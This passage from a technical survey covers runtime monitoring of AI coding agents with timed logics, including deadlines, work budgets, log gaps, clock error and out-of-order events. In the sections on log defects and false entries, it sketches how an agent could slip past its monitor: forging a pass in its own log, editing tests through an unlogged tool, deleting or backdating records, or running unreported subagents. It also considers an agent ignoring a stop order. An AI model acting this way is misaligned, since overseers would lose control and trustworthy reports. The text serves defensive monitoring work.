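A wait of 0 means the verdict could come immediately, not that it has come. If both numbers are infinite, no verdict will ever come and the user can switch the monitor off. For nondeterministic automata, the earlier paper by Grosen and colleagues gives an estimate that is never too long but may be too short.

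### Rewriting the formula after each event

The simplest way to follow a run is to keep only the part of the formula that the run still has to fulfil. After each event, the monitor rewrites this remainder, a method known as progression. In Winkler and colleagues' version for untimed logic, a proposition becomes "true" if the event contains it and "false" otherwise. The monitor rewrites both sides of an "and" or an "or" separately. An until becomes

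ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ))

where φ′ and ψ′ are the rewritten forms of φ and ψ. Either ψ is fulfilled by this event, or φ is and the whole until carries over to the next one.

For timed formulas, the monitor also has to subtract the time since the last event from every open time limit. Duration terms work in a similar way, except that the monitor subtracts elapsed time from the window and working time from the budget:

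| Minute | Event | Remaining deadline | Remaining budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | assign, start | ◇[0,40] pass | ∫^40 working ≤ 25 |
| 12 | end, ask | ◇[0,28] pass | ∫^28 working ≤ 13 |
| 20 | approve, start | ◇[0,20] pass | ∫^20 working ≤ 13 |
| 31 | end, pass | true | ∫^9 working ≤ 2 |
| 38 | none | true | ∫^2 working ≤ 2 |

At minute 38, the window has two minutes left, which can contain at most two minutes of work. The last formula in the budget column is therefore true on every continuation, and the monitor can confirm the budget before the window closes.

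The remainder can grow as the user assigns more tasks. If the user assigns a second repair at minute 5, the remainder at minute 12 contains ◇[0,28] pass ∧ ◇[0,33] pass, with one deadline for each repair. A good program simplifies this to ◇[0,28] pass, because meeting the earlier deadline also meets the later one. Without such simplification, the formula for an always-on agent with many open tasks would keep getting longer.

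Rewriting alone does not anticipate. In the example with the failed test run at minute 37, the remainder includes

◇[0,3] pass ∧ □[0,5] ¬pass

No continuation can satisfy this formula, but it is not literally "false", so a monitor that only rewrites formulas would not report a violation yet. Winkler and colleagues therefore check after each event whether the remainder is satisfiable. If the formula is already true of the trace so far, they check whether a continuation could still make it false.

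They compared rewriting with the usual method, which builds an automaton before the run. The automaton covers every possible trace, and building it can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Rewriting deals only with the trace that occurs. On formulas without arithmetic, rewriting handled 18% more of the benchmarks, because the automaton method ran out of time on large formulas. Where both succeeded, the automaton method was about twice as fast. Running the two in parallel handled about 30% more benchmarks than the automaton method alone. On formulas with arithmetic, such as "the price never rises", rewriting was faster and handled more cases. None of the formulas had time limits, so the results do not show how long a satisfiability check for MITL would take during a run.

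### Keeping a window of recent events

A formula with finite time limits depends on only a limited stretch of the trace, so a monitor can store that stretch and discard everything older. *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual table for this, with one row for each recent time step and one column for each part of the formula. Each cell contains the truth value of one part at one step, as far as the trace so far determines it. At every step the monitor adds a row, updates the cells and drops the oldest row.

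With one-minute steps, the repair job's cell for ◇[0,40] pass at minute 0 starts as unknown. When the tests pass at minute 31, the monitor fills in "true" for minutes 0 to 31 all at once, since each is within 40 minutes of the pass. If the tests never passed, the cell for minute 0 would become "false" after the step for minute 40.

Under Hebballi and colleagues' counting method, the formula assign → ◇[0,40] pass needs 42 rows and two columns, or 84 cells, when each step is one minute. With one-millisecond steps, it would need about 4.8 million cells. A monitor can save memory by storing only the moments when something happens, because an agent that makes one call a minute produces few events in 40 minutes.

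The method can also report results late. A monitor that reads results only from the oldest row would report the repair job's success after minute 40, although the cell has contained "true" since minute 31. The method also doesn't find conflicts between rules, because it computes each cell from events that have already occurred. After the failed test run at minute 37, the deadline's cell remains unknown until the deadline passes.

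Hebballi and colleagues instead build the monitor as a tree, with a small evaluator for each operator that passes its results up to the next. Their chip design runs at 1.25 GHz and handles formulas with up to 16 propositions and time limits of up to 256 steps. A 40-minute limit would fit, since it takes 240 steps of ten seconds each. Users can load a new formula without changing the chip. A coding agent, however, produces events far too slowly to need a hardware monitor.

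For agents, the main advantage of windows is that they can store data as well as truth values. MonPoly, a tool by Basin and colleagues, uses a sliding window to monitor MFOTL, the logic with variables for tasks and files. The rule □ ∀x (assign(x) → ◇[0,40] done(x)) shows what such a monitor needs to remember. In the earlier example with two tasks, it can keep a table of the tasks that are still open:

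| Minute | Event | Open tasks and their deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | assign(repair) | repair: 40 |
| 5 | assign(documentation) | repair: 40, documentation: 45 |
| 30 | done(documentation) | repair: 40 |
| After 40 | none | repair: overdue |

The monitor can report which task is late. The table never contains more tasks than the user assigned in the last 40 minutes, no matter how many the agent has handled before.

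According to the earlier paper by Grosen and colleagues, MonPoly supports an expressive part of MFOTL but is limited to safety properties, whose violations always show in a finite trace. It also uses discrete time, so the earlier warning about rounded timestamps applies. A window monitor cannot handle a rule like request(r) → ◇decision(r), because ◇ has no time limit and no finite window is long enough.

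### Tracking clock values with zones

Another method translates the formula into a timed automaton and follows the automaton's state during the run. For the deadline rule □(assign → ◇[0,40] pass), an automaton with one clock, x, is enough. It has three locations:

| Location | Meaning | How the automaton leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Free | No task is open | *assign* sets x to 0 and leads to Open |
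| Open | A task is waiting for a pass | *pass* with x ≤ 40 leads to Free; any event with x > 40 leads to Failed |
| Failed | The agent has missed a deadline | It never does |

If the user assigns another repair while one is open, the automaton does not reset x, because the older task is due first and a pass that meets its deadline also meets the later one.

Before the run, the monitor computes which states are *live*, meaning that some continuation from them satisfies the formula. There are infinitely many states because x can have any value, so the monitor groups them using *zones*, which are sets of clock values defined by limits on clocks and on the differences between them, such as 0 ≤ x ≤ 40. Working backwards through the automaton, the monitor computes that Free is live for every value of x, Open is live for 0 ≤ x ≤ 40, and Failed is never live.

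During the repair job, the automaton enters Open at minute 0. The clock x is at 12 and 20 at the next two entries, both within the live zone, and the pass at minute 31 returns the automaton to Free. In the stop variant, the automaton is still in Open when x exceeds 40, so it has no live state and the monitor reports a violation.

The verdict "satisfied" requires the second automaton, the one for the negated formula. This automaton accepts traces in which the agent misses some deadline. The missed deadline could belong to any task, so the monitor tracks all the possibilities at once. After the pass at minute 31, the possibility "the first task" is no longer live, but "some later task" is. The monitor reports "satisfied" only when no possibility is live. This happens at minute 31 for the single deadline ◇[0,40] pass, but never for a rule about all future tasks.

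Grosen and colleagues' algorithm, as printed in the earlier paper, gives a verdict only when an event arrives, so in the stop variant it would wait forever after minute 24.5. The 2025 paper corrects this by letting the clocks advance between events. Grosen and colleagues also show how to compute, with simple operations on zones, the earliest time at which the verdict could change if no event arrives. At minute 24.5 that time is 15.5 minutes away, so the monitor can set a timer and do nothing until then.

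The earlier paper reports no timings because the method had not yet been implemented. Zones can also represent event times that are known only approximately, and they combine well with a model of what the agent can do.

The method has two limits that matter for agents. All clocks in a timed automaton advance at the same rate and none can pause, so a clock cannot add up the time an agent spends working in several separate stretches. An automaton also has a fixed number of clocks, but an agent may have any number of named tasks open, each with its own deadline.

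| | Rewriting | Sliding window | Zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | None | None | Build two automata and find their live states |
| Memory during the run | The remaining formula | Recent events and truth values | Possible locations and clock values |
| Delay | None with a satisfiability check; otherwise conflicts between rules appear late | Up to the length of the window | None if the monitor also reads a clock |
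| Suitable goals | Those with rewriting rules; early verdicts also need decidable satisfiability | Finite time limits, including rules about named tasks | MITL, without named tasks or accumulated time |

For the repair job, all three methods need very little memory, so the choice depends on the goal. A user with many named tasks needs a window. Zones are better when several rules could conflict and an early warning is valuable, provided the automata do not become too large.

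### Preparing a duration formula before the run

Checking the budget requires a method that can evaluate duration terms. Pedro and colleagues do this for RMTL-∫, the restricted logic with durations, in two stages. Before the run, a program replaces each duration with a new variable between 0 and the length of the window, eliminates the quantifiers, and puts the durations back. The elimination can take doubly exponential time, but the program does it only once.

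This stage can also expose mistakes. One of Pedro and colleagues' examples, with *working* as its proposition, is

x < ∫^(x+1) (working ∧ x < 10)

A user might put ∃x in front to require a stretch of the run with less than a minute of idle time. Elimination shows the result is true on every trace. A negative x, such as −0.5, satisfies the inequality even if the agent never works, because a duration is never below 0. The user therefore has to add 0 ≤ x.

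This method does not remove every quantifier. The earlier formula that counts work only until the repair is complete contains a variable for the length of the window. Replacing the durations with new variables discards how they depend on the window in the actual trace, so the monitor must handle that formula during the run. Inequalities inside an until are also difficult, and the program can move them outside only in certain patterns. Pedro and colleagues do not formally describe the step that generates the conditions on the new variables.

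Their three-valued version of the logic adds terms for the smallest and largest x that make a formula true. In the repair job, 28 is the smallest x between 0 and 40 that satisfies 20 ≤ ∫^x working, because the agent has worked for a total of 20 minutes by minute 28. If the threshold is 25 minutes instead, no x in that range satisfies the formula, so the term has no value and any comparison with it remains undetermined, even after the run ends.

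### Evaluating durations during the run

The second stage evaluates the formula on the trace so far. A proposition is undetermined wherever the trace does not yet reach, and the other values follow from that. (In this paper the symbol ⊥ means "undetermined", whereas Grosen and colleagues use it for "violated".)

The rule for until needs care. The formula φ U_<γ ψ is true at time t if ψ is definitely true at some later time t′ within the limit and φ is definitely true at every moment between t and t′. For the formula to be false, every possible t′ has to fail. A given t′ fails if ψ is definitely false there or if φ is definitely false at some moment before it. The formula is therefore false exactly when

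for every t′ with t < t′ < t + γ, if ψ is not definitely false at t′, then φ is definitely false at some t″ with t < t″ < t′.

In all other cases it is undetermined. The paper prints "φ is false at t′" in place of "ψ is not definitely false at t′", which appears to be a misprint. ◇ is an until whose left-hand side is "true", which is never false, so the printed condition would hold automatically. Every ◇ formula would count as false, even ◇pass on a run in which the tests pass.

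Durations cause a more serious problem, because the paper's definition and its algorithm do not match. Under the definition, a duration has a value only once the condition's value is known throughout the window, so the verdict on the 25-minute budget always comes at minute 40. The definition is therefore impartial but not anticipatory. An agent that works without a break exceeds the budget just after minute 25, but the monitor reports this 15 minutes late.

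The algorithm instead counts the unknown part of the window as time without work. At minute 20 it would find 20 minutes of work for the same agent and report that the budget formula is true. After minute 25 it would report that the formula is false. Pedro and colleagues introduced the third value to prevent such reversals, so counting unknown time this way looks like an oversight.

A monitor can avoid both problems by keeping a lower and an upper bound on the agent's total working time. If the agent has worked for w minutes by minute t, its total at minute 40 will lie between w and w + (40 − t). The budget is violated as soon as w exceeds 25, and satisfied as soon as w + (40 − t) is at most 25. For the repair job, this gives "satisfied" at minute 38, the same result as rewriting.

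For a trace with n intervals and a formula of size m, measured by its temporal operators, Pedro and colleagues give a lower bound on the evaluation time of

2n²m − 4n² + nm − 2n

steps. With 1,000 intervals and ten operators, that is about 16 million. A single duration takes time proportional to n, because the monitor only has to add up the intervals in the window. The paper concludes that the whole evaluation takes polynomial time, but a lower bound cannot establish this. Nested operators may cost more, because the algorithm evaluates the inner operator afresh at each interval of the outer window.

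Pedro and colleagues tested the algorithm on generated formulas and traces, using an ordinary laptop processor. They report that the running times agreed with their bound and that the method can handle both millions of samples and formulas with hundreds of operators.

Nested durations, such as ∫^60 (8 < ∫^10 working), slowed the monitor more than nested untils did. This example measures the total time in the next hour at which the agent will work for more than eight of the following ten minutes. The monitor can stop evaluating an until once it finds a moment that determines the result, but it has to cover a duration's whole window, and nesting makes it compute the inner total repeatedly. Pedro and colleagues expect deep nesting to be rare in specifications that people write by hand, and none of the repair job's budgets needs it.

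## Gaps, delays and clock errors in the record

The methods for unfinished runs assume that the monitor has every past event with its correct time, so that only the future is unknown. Real logs have defects, and each kind leaves something different open:

| Defect | Example in the repair job | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Lost event | The logging software crashes and loses the entries from minutes 22 to 28 | What happened in those six minutes |
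| Late event | The entry for the pass at minute 31 reaches the monitor at minute 45 | Nothing, once the entry arrives |
| Wrong timestamp | The server's clock is two minutes ahead, so the pass carries the time 33 | When the event happened |
| Invisible event | The agent edits the tests through a tool that logs nothing | Whether such an edit happened at any time in the run |
| Disagreeing logs | The agent's log contains a pass at minute 31, but the server's log contains a failure | Which log is right |
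| False entry | Someone adds a pass that never happened | Whether anything from that source is true |

Late entries and wrongly timed entries are easy to confuse. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a review of how intrusion detection systems use timestamps, distinguishes *event time*, when an action occurred according to the sensor, from *observation time*, when the record reaches the analysis. An entry that arrives at minute 45 with an event time of minute 31 is late but accurate. If the collecting software instead stamps entries on arrival, the same delay produces a wrong timestamp, and the tests appear to have passed at minute 45, five minutes after the deadline.

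### What holds in every filling

A gap is a period when events may have occurred without being recorded in the trace. A filling is a possible complete trace that is consistent with everything observed. The three verdicts are defined as they are for unfinished runs, but using fillings instead of continuations, so a verdict is final only if every filling gives the same result.

The future is itself a gap, one that never ends, so a filling also includes one way in which the run could continue. A final verdict that follows this definition is sound, because it remains correct however the gaps are filled and the run continues. The monitor never has to retract it, since new entries can rule out fillings but cannot add any. (All of this assumes that the entries are true.)

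Under this definition, one recorded pass is enough to confirm that the deadline was met, but the monitor can report a miss only if the log would have captured any pass during the 40 minutes. If a log is full of gaps but contains a pass at minute 31, every filling contains that pass, so ◇[0,40] pass is satisfied. If the log's only gap runs from minute 30 to 33 and the pass happened then, the monitor cannot report a missed deadline at minute 41, because the tests pass during the gap in some fillings.

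The reverse is true of prohibitions. A single recorded deletion refutes □¬delete, but showing that the agent deleted nothing requires a complete record.

Heinzl and Nissl make the same point about logins. "A login was recorded" and "a login occurred" are different statements, and failing to derive that a login occurred is not the same as deriving that none did. A system that treats an unrecorded event as one that did not happen assumes that the log is complete. They argue that the system should make this assumption explicit for the events and period concerned.

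Some goals require one event to occur and another not to. The formula ¬edit-tests U[0,40] pass requires a pass within 40 minutes, with no edits to the tests before it. In the gap variant, the log shows a pass at minute 31 but is missing minutes 22 to 28, when the agent could have edited the tests, so the verdict is undetermined. A gap after the pass would not have affected the verdict.

### Working time across a gap

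In the gap variant, the log accounts for 17 minutes of work, and the agent may have worked for all, some or none of the missing six. Its working time is therefore between 17 and 23 minutes. Once the 40-minute window is over, this is enough to judge some budgets but not others:

| Budget | If the agent was idle in the gap (17 minutes) | If it worked throughout (23 minutes) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
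| 25 minutes | Within budget | Within budget | Satisfied |
| 19 minutes | Within budget | Over budget | Undetermined |
| 16 minutes | Over budget | Over budget | Violated |

Let K be the recorded working time in the window and G the total length of the gaps. The true total lies between K and K + G, so a budget of β minutes is satisfied if K + G ≤ β and violated if K > β. While the window is still open, the monitor also adds the remaining time to the upper bound, as it does without gaps. In the gap variant, it can confirm that the 25-minute budget is met at minute 38, as early as it could with the full record, because the agent worked throughout the gap.

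If the logging software writes the running total of working time into every entry, a monitor can still check budgets when entries are missing. The entry at minute 28 would then contain 20, and adding the last three minutes gives 23. With this total, the monitor can check all three budgets without recovering any lost entries, provided the counter kept running during the failure.

Knowledge about the agent can also rule out some ways of filling gaps in the record. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties* combines such assumptions with observations in which both the events and their times may be uncertain. A user who knows how often the agent usually pauses could estimate the probability that it exceeded 19 minutes, but that estimate would not be a sound verdict on whether it did.

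### A stop order during the gap

Now suppose the user orders a stop at minute 24 of the gap variant. The order is in the operator's log, a separate file with no gap. Under the stop rule, the agent must be idle by minute 25 and stay idle until the user resumes the task.

The agent's log begins again at minute 28 and shows a call in progress, while the operator's log contains no *resume*. The agent was therefore working three minutes after the limit without permission. Either it never stopped during the gap, or it stopped and started again too soon. Both cases violate the rule, so the monitor can report a violation even though it has no record of the minutes in which the agent should have stopped.

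If the agent's log instead shows it idle at minute 28, the monitor cannot determine whether it obeyed in time. The agent may have stopped at minute 24.5, as in the stop variant, or it may have ignored the order until minute 27. The first filling satisfies the rule and the second breaks it. Further idleness after minute 28 does not settle the matter, because the verdict depends on what happened between minutes 25 and 28. If the log had resumed at minute 24.8 and shown the agent idle from then on, the monitor could have confirmed that the agent obeyed in time.

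The conclusion that there was a violation also depends on the operator's log being complete. If that log had lost its entries from minutes 24 to 28 too, one of them could have been a *resume*, and work at minute 28 would not prove a violation.

### Undetermined durations in RMTL-∫

RMTL-∫, the restricted logic with durations, has a third truth value, but Pedro and colleagues designed that value for the unseen future, not for gaps in the record. In their traces each state begins where the previous one ends, so a trace can end early but cannot have a gap in the middle.

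If we drop that requirement, *working* is undetermined from minute 22 to 28 of the gap variant. Under their definition, ∫^40 working then has no value, even after the window has closed. The verdict is therefore "undetermined" for all three budgets, even the 16-minute budget, which the 17 minutes of recorded work already exceed. These verdicts are never wrong, but they don't use the recorded work.

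The printed algorithm has the opposite fault, because its indicator function lacks the definition's separate value, −1, for undetermined moments. It counts the gap as idle time, just as it does the unseen future, so the total is 17:

| Budget | Verdict from the bounds | RMTL-∫ definition | Printed algorithm | Truth (23 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | Satisfied | Undetermined | Satisfied | Within budget |
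| 19 minutes | Undetermined | Undetermined | Satisfied | Over budget |
| 16 minutes | Violated | Undetermined | Violated | Over budget |

The algorithm therefore wrongly passes the 19-minute budget. (This calculation assumes that the algorithm multiplies each indicator value by the length of its interval. The paper prints a multiplication by t′, which appears to be the interval's end time. That would weight the job's two stretches of work by 12 and 31, for a total of 43 minutes, so it is probably a misprint.)

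The algorithm computes the time during which a condition is *definitely* true, so running it on "working" gives a lower bound on the agent's working time. Running it again on ¬working gives the time the agent was definitely idle, which is 17 minutes (eight of waiting plus nine after completion). Subtracting this from the 40-minute window gives an upper bound of 23 minutes.

### Events that arrive out of order

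Holding back all entries to sort them before evaluation lets a monitor handle late ones, but it delays the verdict even when the entries already received would settle it. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) presents a monitor that processes each message as soon as it arrives, even if it is out of order. The monitor is intended for distributed systems whose messages to it may be delayed, reordered or lost.

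Their monitor represents what it knows as a sequence of instants and gaps. At the start there is a single gap, [0,∞), and messages can change the sequence in three ways:

- An event at a new time splits the gap around it into two.
- Information that nothing happened in a gap removes the gap.
- Further information about a known event fills in its details.

Suppose that the first entry to arrive from the repair job is the pass at minute 31, followed by the assignment:

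| Knowledge after | Sequence |
|---|---|
| No messages | [0,∞) |
| pass at 31 | [0,31), {31: pass}, (31,∞) |
| assign at 0 | {0: assign}, (0,31), {31: pass}, (31,∞) |

Two entries, the assignment and the passing test run, are enough to decide the verdict. The tests passed within 40 minutes of the assignment, and no entry that arrives later for the gap between them can change that.

The monitor computes these verdicts with Kleene's three-valued logic, in which "true or unknown" is true, "false and unknown" is false, and "true and unknown" is unknown. Replacing an unknown value with a known one never reverses a result that is already true or false. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu prove that the same holds for whole formulas, including those with time intervals, so filling a gap in the record never overturns a true or false verdict.

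This proves that the monitor is sound. The monitor is complete only in a weaker sense than the definition by fillings requires. It reports a verdict as soon as the three-valued calculation produces one, but that calculation can return "unknown" even when every filling gives the same verdict. For example, it returns "unknown" for "p or not p" when p is unknown. Basin and colleagues give the formula □(p ∧ ◇¬p), which requires p to hold always and also to fail at some point. No trace satisfies it, but their monitor reports a violation only after it receives an event at which p is false.

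They accept this weakness because a monitor that always found the verdict shared by all fillings would have to solve MTL's satisfiability problem, which is undecidable. Computing the three-valued verdict takes polynomial time without data values, but adding them makes the problem PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory but may take exponential time.

If every message eventually arrives, the monitor eventually reports violations and satisfactions, however long the delays. If messages can be lost, the verdicts it reports are still correct, but it may never reach some verdicts. A monitor that has waited an hour for an entry often cannot determine whether the entry is lost or delayed.

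The logic has no duration terms, so checking a budget requires a separate calculation of the bounds on working time. Its formulas are also pointwise, meaning they are evaluated only at events. When the monitor removes a gap, this shows only that no event occurred there. The agent may still have been working, since a single long call produces no events between its start and its end.

### Sequence numbers in POLÍMON

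To remove a gap, a monitor needs evidence that no event is missing. *POLÍMON* (Klaedtke, 2024) describes a tool that gets this evidence from sequence numbers. Each component of the monitored system numbers its events 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the monitor has events 3 and 5 from a component but not 4, there is an event between them that it has not yet received. If it has events 5 and 6, no event from that component occurred between them.

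His example is a rule that a ticket seller must wait more than 100 milliseconds before issuing another ticket. Event 4 arrives last (times are in milliseconds from the first event):

| Arrival | Event number | Time | Seller | Verdicts reported on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0 | Alice | None |
| 2nd | 2 | 92 | Bob | None |
| 3rd | 3 | 155 | Charlie | Alice's ticket at 0 obeys the rule |
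| 4th | 5 | 180 | Bob | Bob's ticket at 92 breaks the rule |
| 5th | 6 | 503 | Charlie | Bob's ticket at 180 obeys the rule |
| 6th | 4 | 167 | Charlie | Charlie's ticket at 155 breaks the rule; his ticket at 167 obeys it |

When event 5 arrives, the monitor reports Bob's violation at once, because he issued two tickets 88 milliseconds apart and the missing event 4 cannot change that. After event 6, the monitor does not yet clear Charlie's ticket at 155. His next known ticket is 348 milliseconds later, but event 4 could be a ticket he issued in between. When event 4 arrives, it is another of Charlie's tickets, issued 12 milliseconds after the first.

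Sequence numbers could also settle the 19-minute budget in the gap variant. If the entries on either side of the gap have consecutive numbers, no event occurred between them, not even an *end*, so the call in progress at minute 22 was still in progress at minute 28. The agent worked for the whole six minutes, which brings its total to 23, over the budget. If the numbers jump from 57 to 63, five events are missing and the verdict remains undetermined. The component has to number the events itself, because if the collecting software numbered them on arrival, the numbers would be consecutive even when entries were lost on the way.

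POLÍMON can also close gaps with *watermarks*, messages that mark the record as complete up to a certain time. In stream processing, these usually rely on an assumed maximum delay. If entries never take more than two minutes to arrive, the record of minute 40 is complete by minute 42. A monitor that has not received a pass by then can report a missed deadline, but that report may be false if an entry takes three minutes to arrive.

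Klaedtke lists several assumptions behind the tool's guarantees. All components must be known in advance, they must not send false events, and timestamps must be unique and match the true order of events. An agent that creates its own subagents can break the first assumption. If a subagent does not report to the monitor, no sequence number is missing, and the monitor may proceed as if nothing had happened. Sequence numbers reveal lost entries, but not events that were never logged, such as those from a tool that was never connected to the log.

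Late events barely slow the tool when the formulas contain no data values. It keeps a graph with a node for each part of the formula at each instant and gap, and a new event usually changes only a few nodes. In tests on a four-core processor, each stage of processing took less than 10 microseconds for almost every event. Klaedtke generated the events artificially, added random delays, and found that the delays made almost no difference to the running time.

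Formulas that compare data values, such as the customer in one transaction with the customer in another, were much slower. The evaluation stage took about a millisecond for most events, and late events could increase the running time significantly. Memory use was usually below 256 megabytes, but rose a lot for two of the formulas with data when events arrived out of order. MonPoly, the window-based tool, was generally much faster on formulas with data, but it only works when events arrive in order. A millisecond per event is negligible for a single coding agent, which makes perhaps a few calls a minute, but it could matter to a company that monitors thousands of agents through one stream.

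### How clock error moves a deadline

Even a complete log leaves some verdicts undecided if the timestamps are inexact. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study by Buchholz and Tjaden of about 8,000 web servers, in which only about 74% of the clocks were within 10 seconds of a reference clock. *Distributed Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2024) assumes that every clock is within ε of a reference clock, so an event with timestamp t may have happened at any time from t − ε to t + ε.

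When the assignment and the pass are timed by different clocks, both errors affect the measured delay. With each clock accurate to within 10 seconds, the true delay can be up to 20 seconds shorter or longer than the recorded one:

| Recorded delay | True delay | ◇[0,40] pass |
|---|---|---|
| 31:00 | 30:40 to 31:20 | Satisfied |
| 39:50 | 39:30 to 40:10 | Undetermined |
| 40:10 | 39:50 to 40:30 | Undetermined |
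| 40:30 | 40:10 to 40:50 | Violated |

The monitor in effect has two deadlines, 39:40 for confirming success and 40:20 for reporting a miss. For a plain deadline, an ordinary monitor can do this by checking the formula twice, once with each limit. Adjusting the limits may be harder for more complicated formulas. *On Real-Time Monitoring with Imprecise Timestamps* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2014) identifies classes of MTL formulas for which existing monitors can still be used when clocks are imprecise.

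Clock errors matter most when the time limit is short. In the stop variant, which has a one-minute limit, the operator's log records the order at 24:00 and the agent's log records the last call ending at 24:30. If both clocks are accurate to within 10 seconds, the agent took between 10 and 50 seconds to stop, so it obeyed. If they are accurate only to within 20 seconds, the difference could be anywhere from −10 to 70 seconds, so the agent may have stopped too late, or its call may have ended before the user gave the order. Errors of this size do not affect the violation that the monitor inferred from work at minute 28, because it has a margin of three minutes.

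For a budget, the errors add up. The repair job has two stretches of work, each with a start and an end, so its working time depends on four timestamps. If each timestamp can be wrong by up to half a minute, independently of the others, the 23 minutes of work could be anything from 21 to 25. The job still meets its 25-minute budget, but with no time to spare in the worst case. With ten stretches, the total could be wrong by up to 10 minutes in either direction, while the uncertainty of the deadline would still be at most one minute.

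However, errors are often not independent. If the same clock records both ends of a stretch and is always two minutes fast, the two errors cancel, and only drift and rounding affect the total. Rounding timestamps to the nearest second adds an error of at most 1 second per stretch, or 100 seconds over 100 separate stretches.

The same reasoning applies when the monitor has only arrival times. Fränzle, Grosen and colleagues note that a monitor can rarely assign exact timestamps to what it observes, because the connection to the system adds large, fluctuating delays. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) divides the delay into an unknown constant and a varying part, or jitter, and gives a sound and complete monitoring method. Suppose every entry takes 30 to 35 seconds to arrive. The constant 30 seconds cancels when the monitor subtracts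 one arrival time from another, so the measured time between two events is wrong by at most five seconds. A monitor that assumed a separate error of up to 35 seconds for each entry would leave many more verdicts undetermined.

### The order of nearby events

Clock errors can also reverse the apparent order of events. An agent that has asked for approval must not resume before the approval arrives. In the repair job, the approval arrives and the agent resumes at minute 20. If the user's clock is five seconds fast, the log shows the agent resuming at 20:00 and the approval at 20:05. A monitor that orders events by timestamp then reports a violation that never happened.

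According to Heinzl and Nissl, timestamps alone establish the order of two events only if they differ by more than the sum of the clock errors. But a message must be sent before it arrives, so if the agent's log records which approval message it received before restarting, the monitor can establish that the approval was sent before the restart without comparing clocks. Heinzl and Nissl describe an intrusion detection system that similarly links events on different hosts by following recorded network packets.

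Heinzl and Nissl checked the full text of 160 papers on detection, investigation and related methods, and found none that gave a numerical limit for the clock error remaining after synchronisation. Of the 52 papers whose systems analysed events recorded on a host, none specified when its conclusions would still hold if records were late or missing. These findings are about intrusion detection, but a user who monitors agents with ordinary system logs faces the same questions about clock error and late or missing records.

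### Logs that disagree

When two logs disagree and the user does not know which is right, the monitor has to check the goal against both. If the agent's log shows the tests passing at minute 31 and the server's log shows them passing at minute 33, the deadline is met either way. If the times are 39 and 42, only the first meets the deadline, so the verdict is undetermined. The monitor should not average the two times, because at least one of them is wrong and the average may be wrong too.

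A missing entry puts the two logs in conflict only if the log that lacks it should have recorded the event. The operator's log does not record tool calls, so their absence from it is not a conflict. To tell the difference, the monitor needs a list of the kinds of events each log covers.

Heinzl and Nissl report that researchers have developed methods for both incomplete and conflicting logs. Some auditing tools represent an incomplete log as a structure with three truth values and report violations only for the parts of a policy that the log has enough information to decide. Another method marks the results that cannot be settled because logs are incomplete or conflict. Only the tools for incomplete logs are among the security systems that Heinzl and Nissl audited.

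### False entries

A false entry is worse than a missing one because it excludes what actually happened from the set of fillings. If an agent can write to its own log, it can add a pass at minute 31, and every filling will then contain a pass that never happened. A recorded pass settles whether the deadline was met, however many gaps the log has, but only if the record is genuine.

Checking the log for contradictions may not reveal the forgery, since someone who invents a whole sequence of events can make the times consistent. What a monitor can still conclude depends on what the forger controls. Heinzl and Nissl distinguish four powers over the evidence, which need not occur separately:

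| Power | Example for an agent | What could still reveal the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Change the time attributes of files | It backdates an edited test file | A separate log of file operations |
| Delete or delay single records | It removes the entry for one tool call | Sequence numbers or a tamper-evident log |
| Control one logger or machine | It rewrites its own log | Logs on other machines |
| Control every source of records | It rewrites all the logs | Nothing in the records |

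Tamper-evident logs let a reader detect later changes to stored entries, provided the software that writes the log is trustworthy. They do not show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Even a secure log can lose an event if someone interferes after it happens but before the software stores it.

A correct monitor does not solve this problem, because its verdicts are right only for the input it receives. The correctness proofs that exist for one MFOTL monitor guarantee no more than this. Heinzl and Nissl found that 28 of 38 papers on recent intrusion detectors either assumed that the recording system and its logs were trustworthy or excluded tampering. None of the 38 stated which of its conclusions would still hold if someone deleted, delayed or forged records.

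The practical remedy is to take each event from a source that the agent cannot change. In the repair job, the server that runs the tests can record the pass, and the operator's log can record the assignment and any stop order. Working time is harder to establish because the agent's own log is the main evidence for it. If that log is untrustworthy and there is no other, the total could be anything from 0 to 40 minutes. The company that runs the model can record when each model call begins and ends, which restores a lower bound. An upper bound also requires a trustworthy record of the tool calls.

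## Using a model of the agent to reason about what was not seen

In the gap variant, the log alone puts the agent's working time between 17 and 23 minutes, so the user cannot tell whether the agent kept within a 19-minute budget. Suppose the log also shows that the agent started the full test suite at minute 21, just before the gap. The user knows that the suite takes at least four minutes and that nothing can pause it. The test run must have lasted until minute 25 or later, so the agent worked for at least three of the six missing minutes. This puts its total working time between 20 and 23 minutes, which is over budget.

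This conclusion relies on an assumption model, which describes what the agent and its tools can do. The agent could have stayed within the budget only if the test run ended before minute 25, and the model rules out every filling in which it did.

A maximum duration is less useful here than a minimum. If the software cancels any test run after five minutes, this one ended by minute 26, but the agent could have started another call at once, so the upper bound on its working time stays at 23 minutes. Lowering the bound requires a model that also limits what the agent can do next. Suppose the agent needs approval after every test run, and the operator's complete log contains no approval before minute 28. Then the agent was idle from minute 26 at the latest and worked for at most 21 minutes in total.

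### A fourth verdict

Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, build a monitor that reasons in this way. The user writes the property in MITL and the assumption as a timed automaton. The monitor then considers every infinite trace that agrees with the observations and that the automaton accepts:

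| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Out of model | No trace fits both the observations and the assumption |
| Satisfied | At least one trace fits, and every trace that fits satisfies the property |
| Violated | At least one trace fits, and no trace that fits satisfies the property |
| Undetermined | Some traces that fit satisfy the property and others do not |

Without the first verdict, a false assumption could make a property count as both satisfied and violated, because any statement about all members of an empty set is true.

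Impartiality now holds in a weaker form. A verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" can never change to its opposite or back to "undetermined", but it can change to "out of model" if a later entry contradicts the assumption. Such a verdict is therefore sound only if the assumption is true.

### Observations with uncertain times and contents

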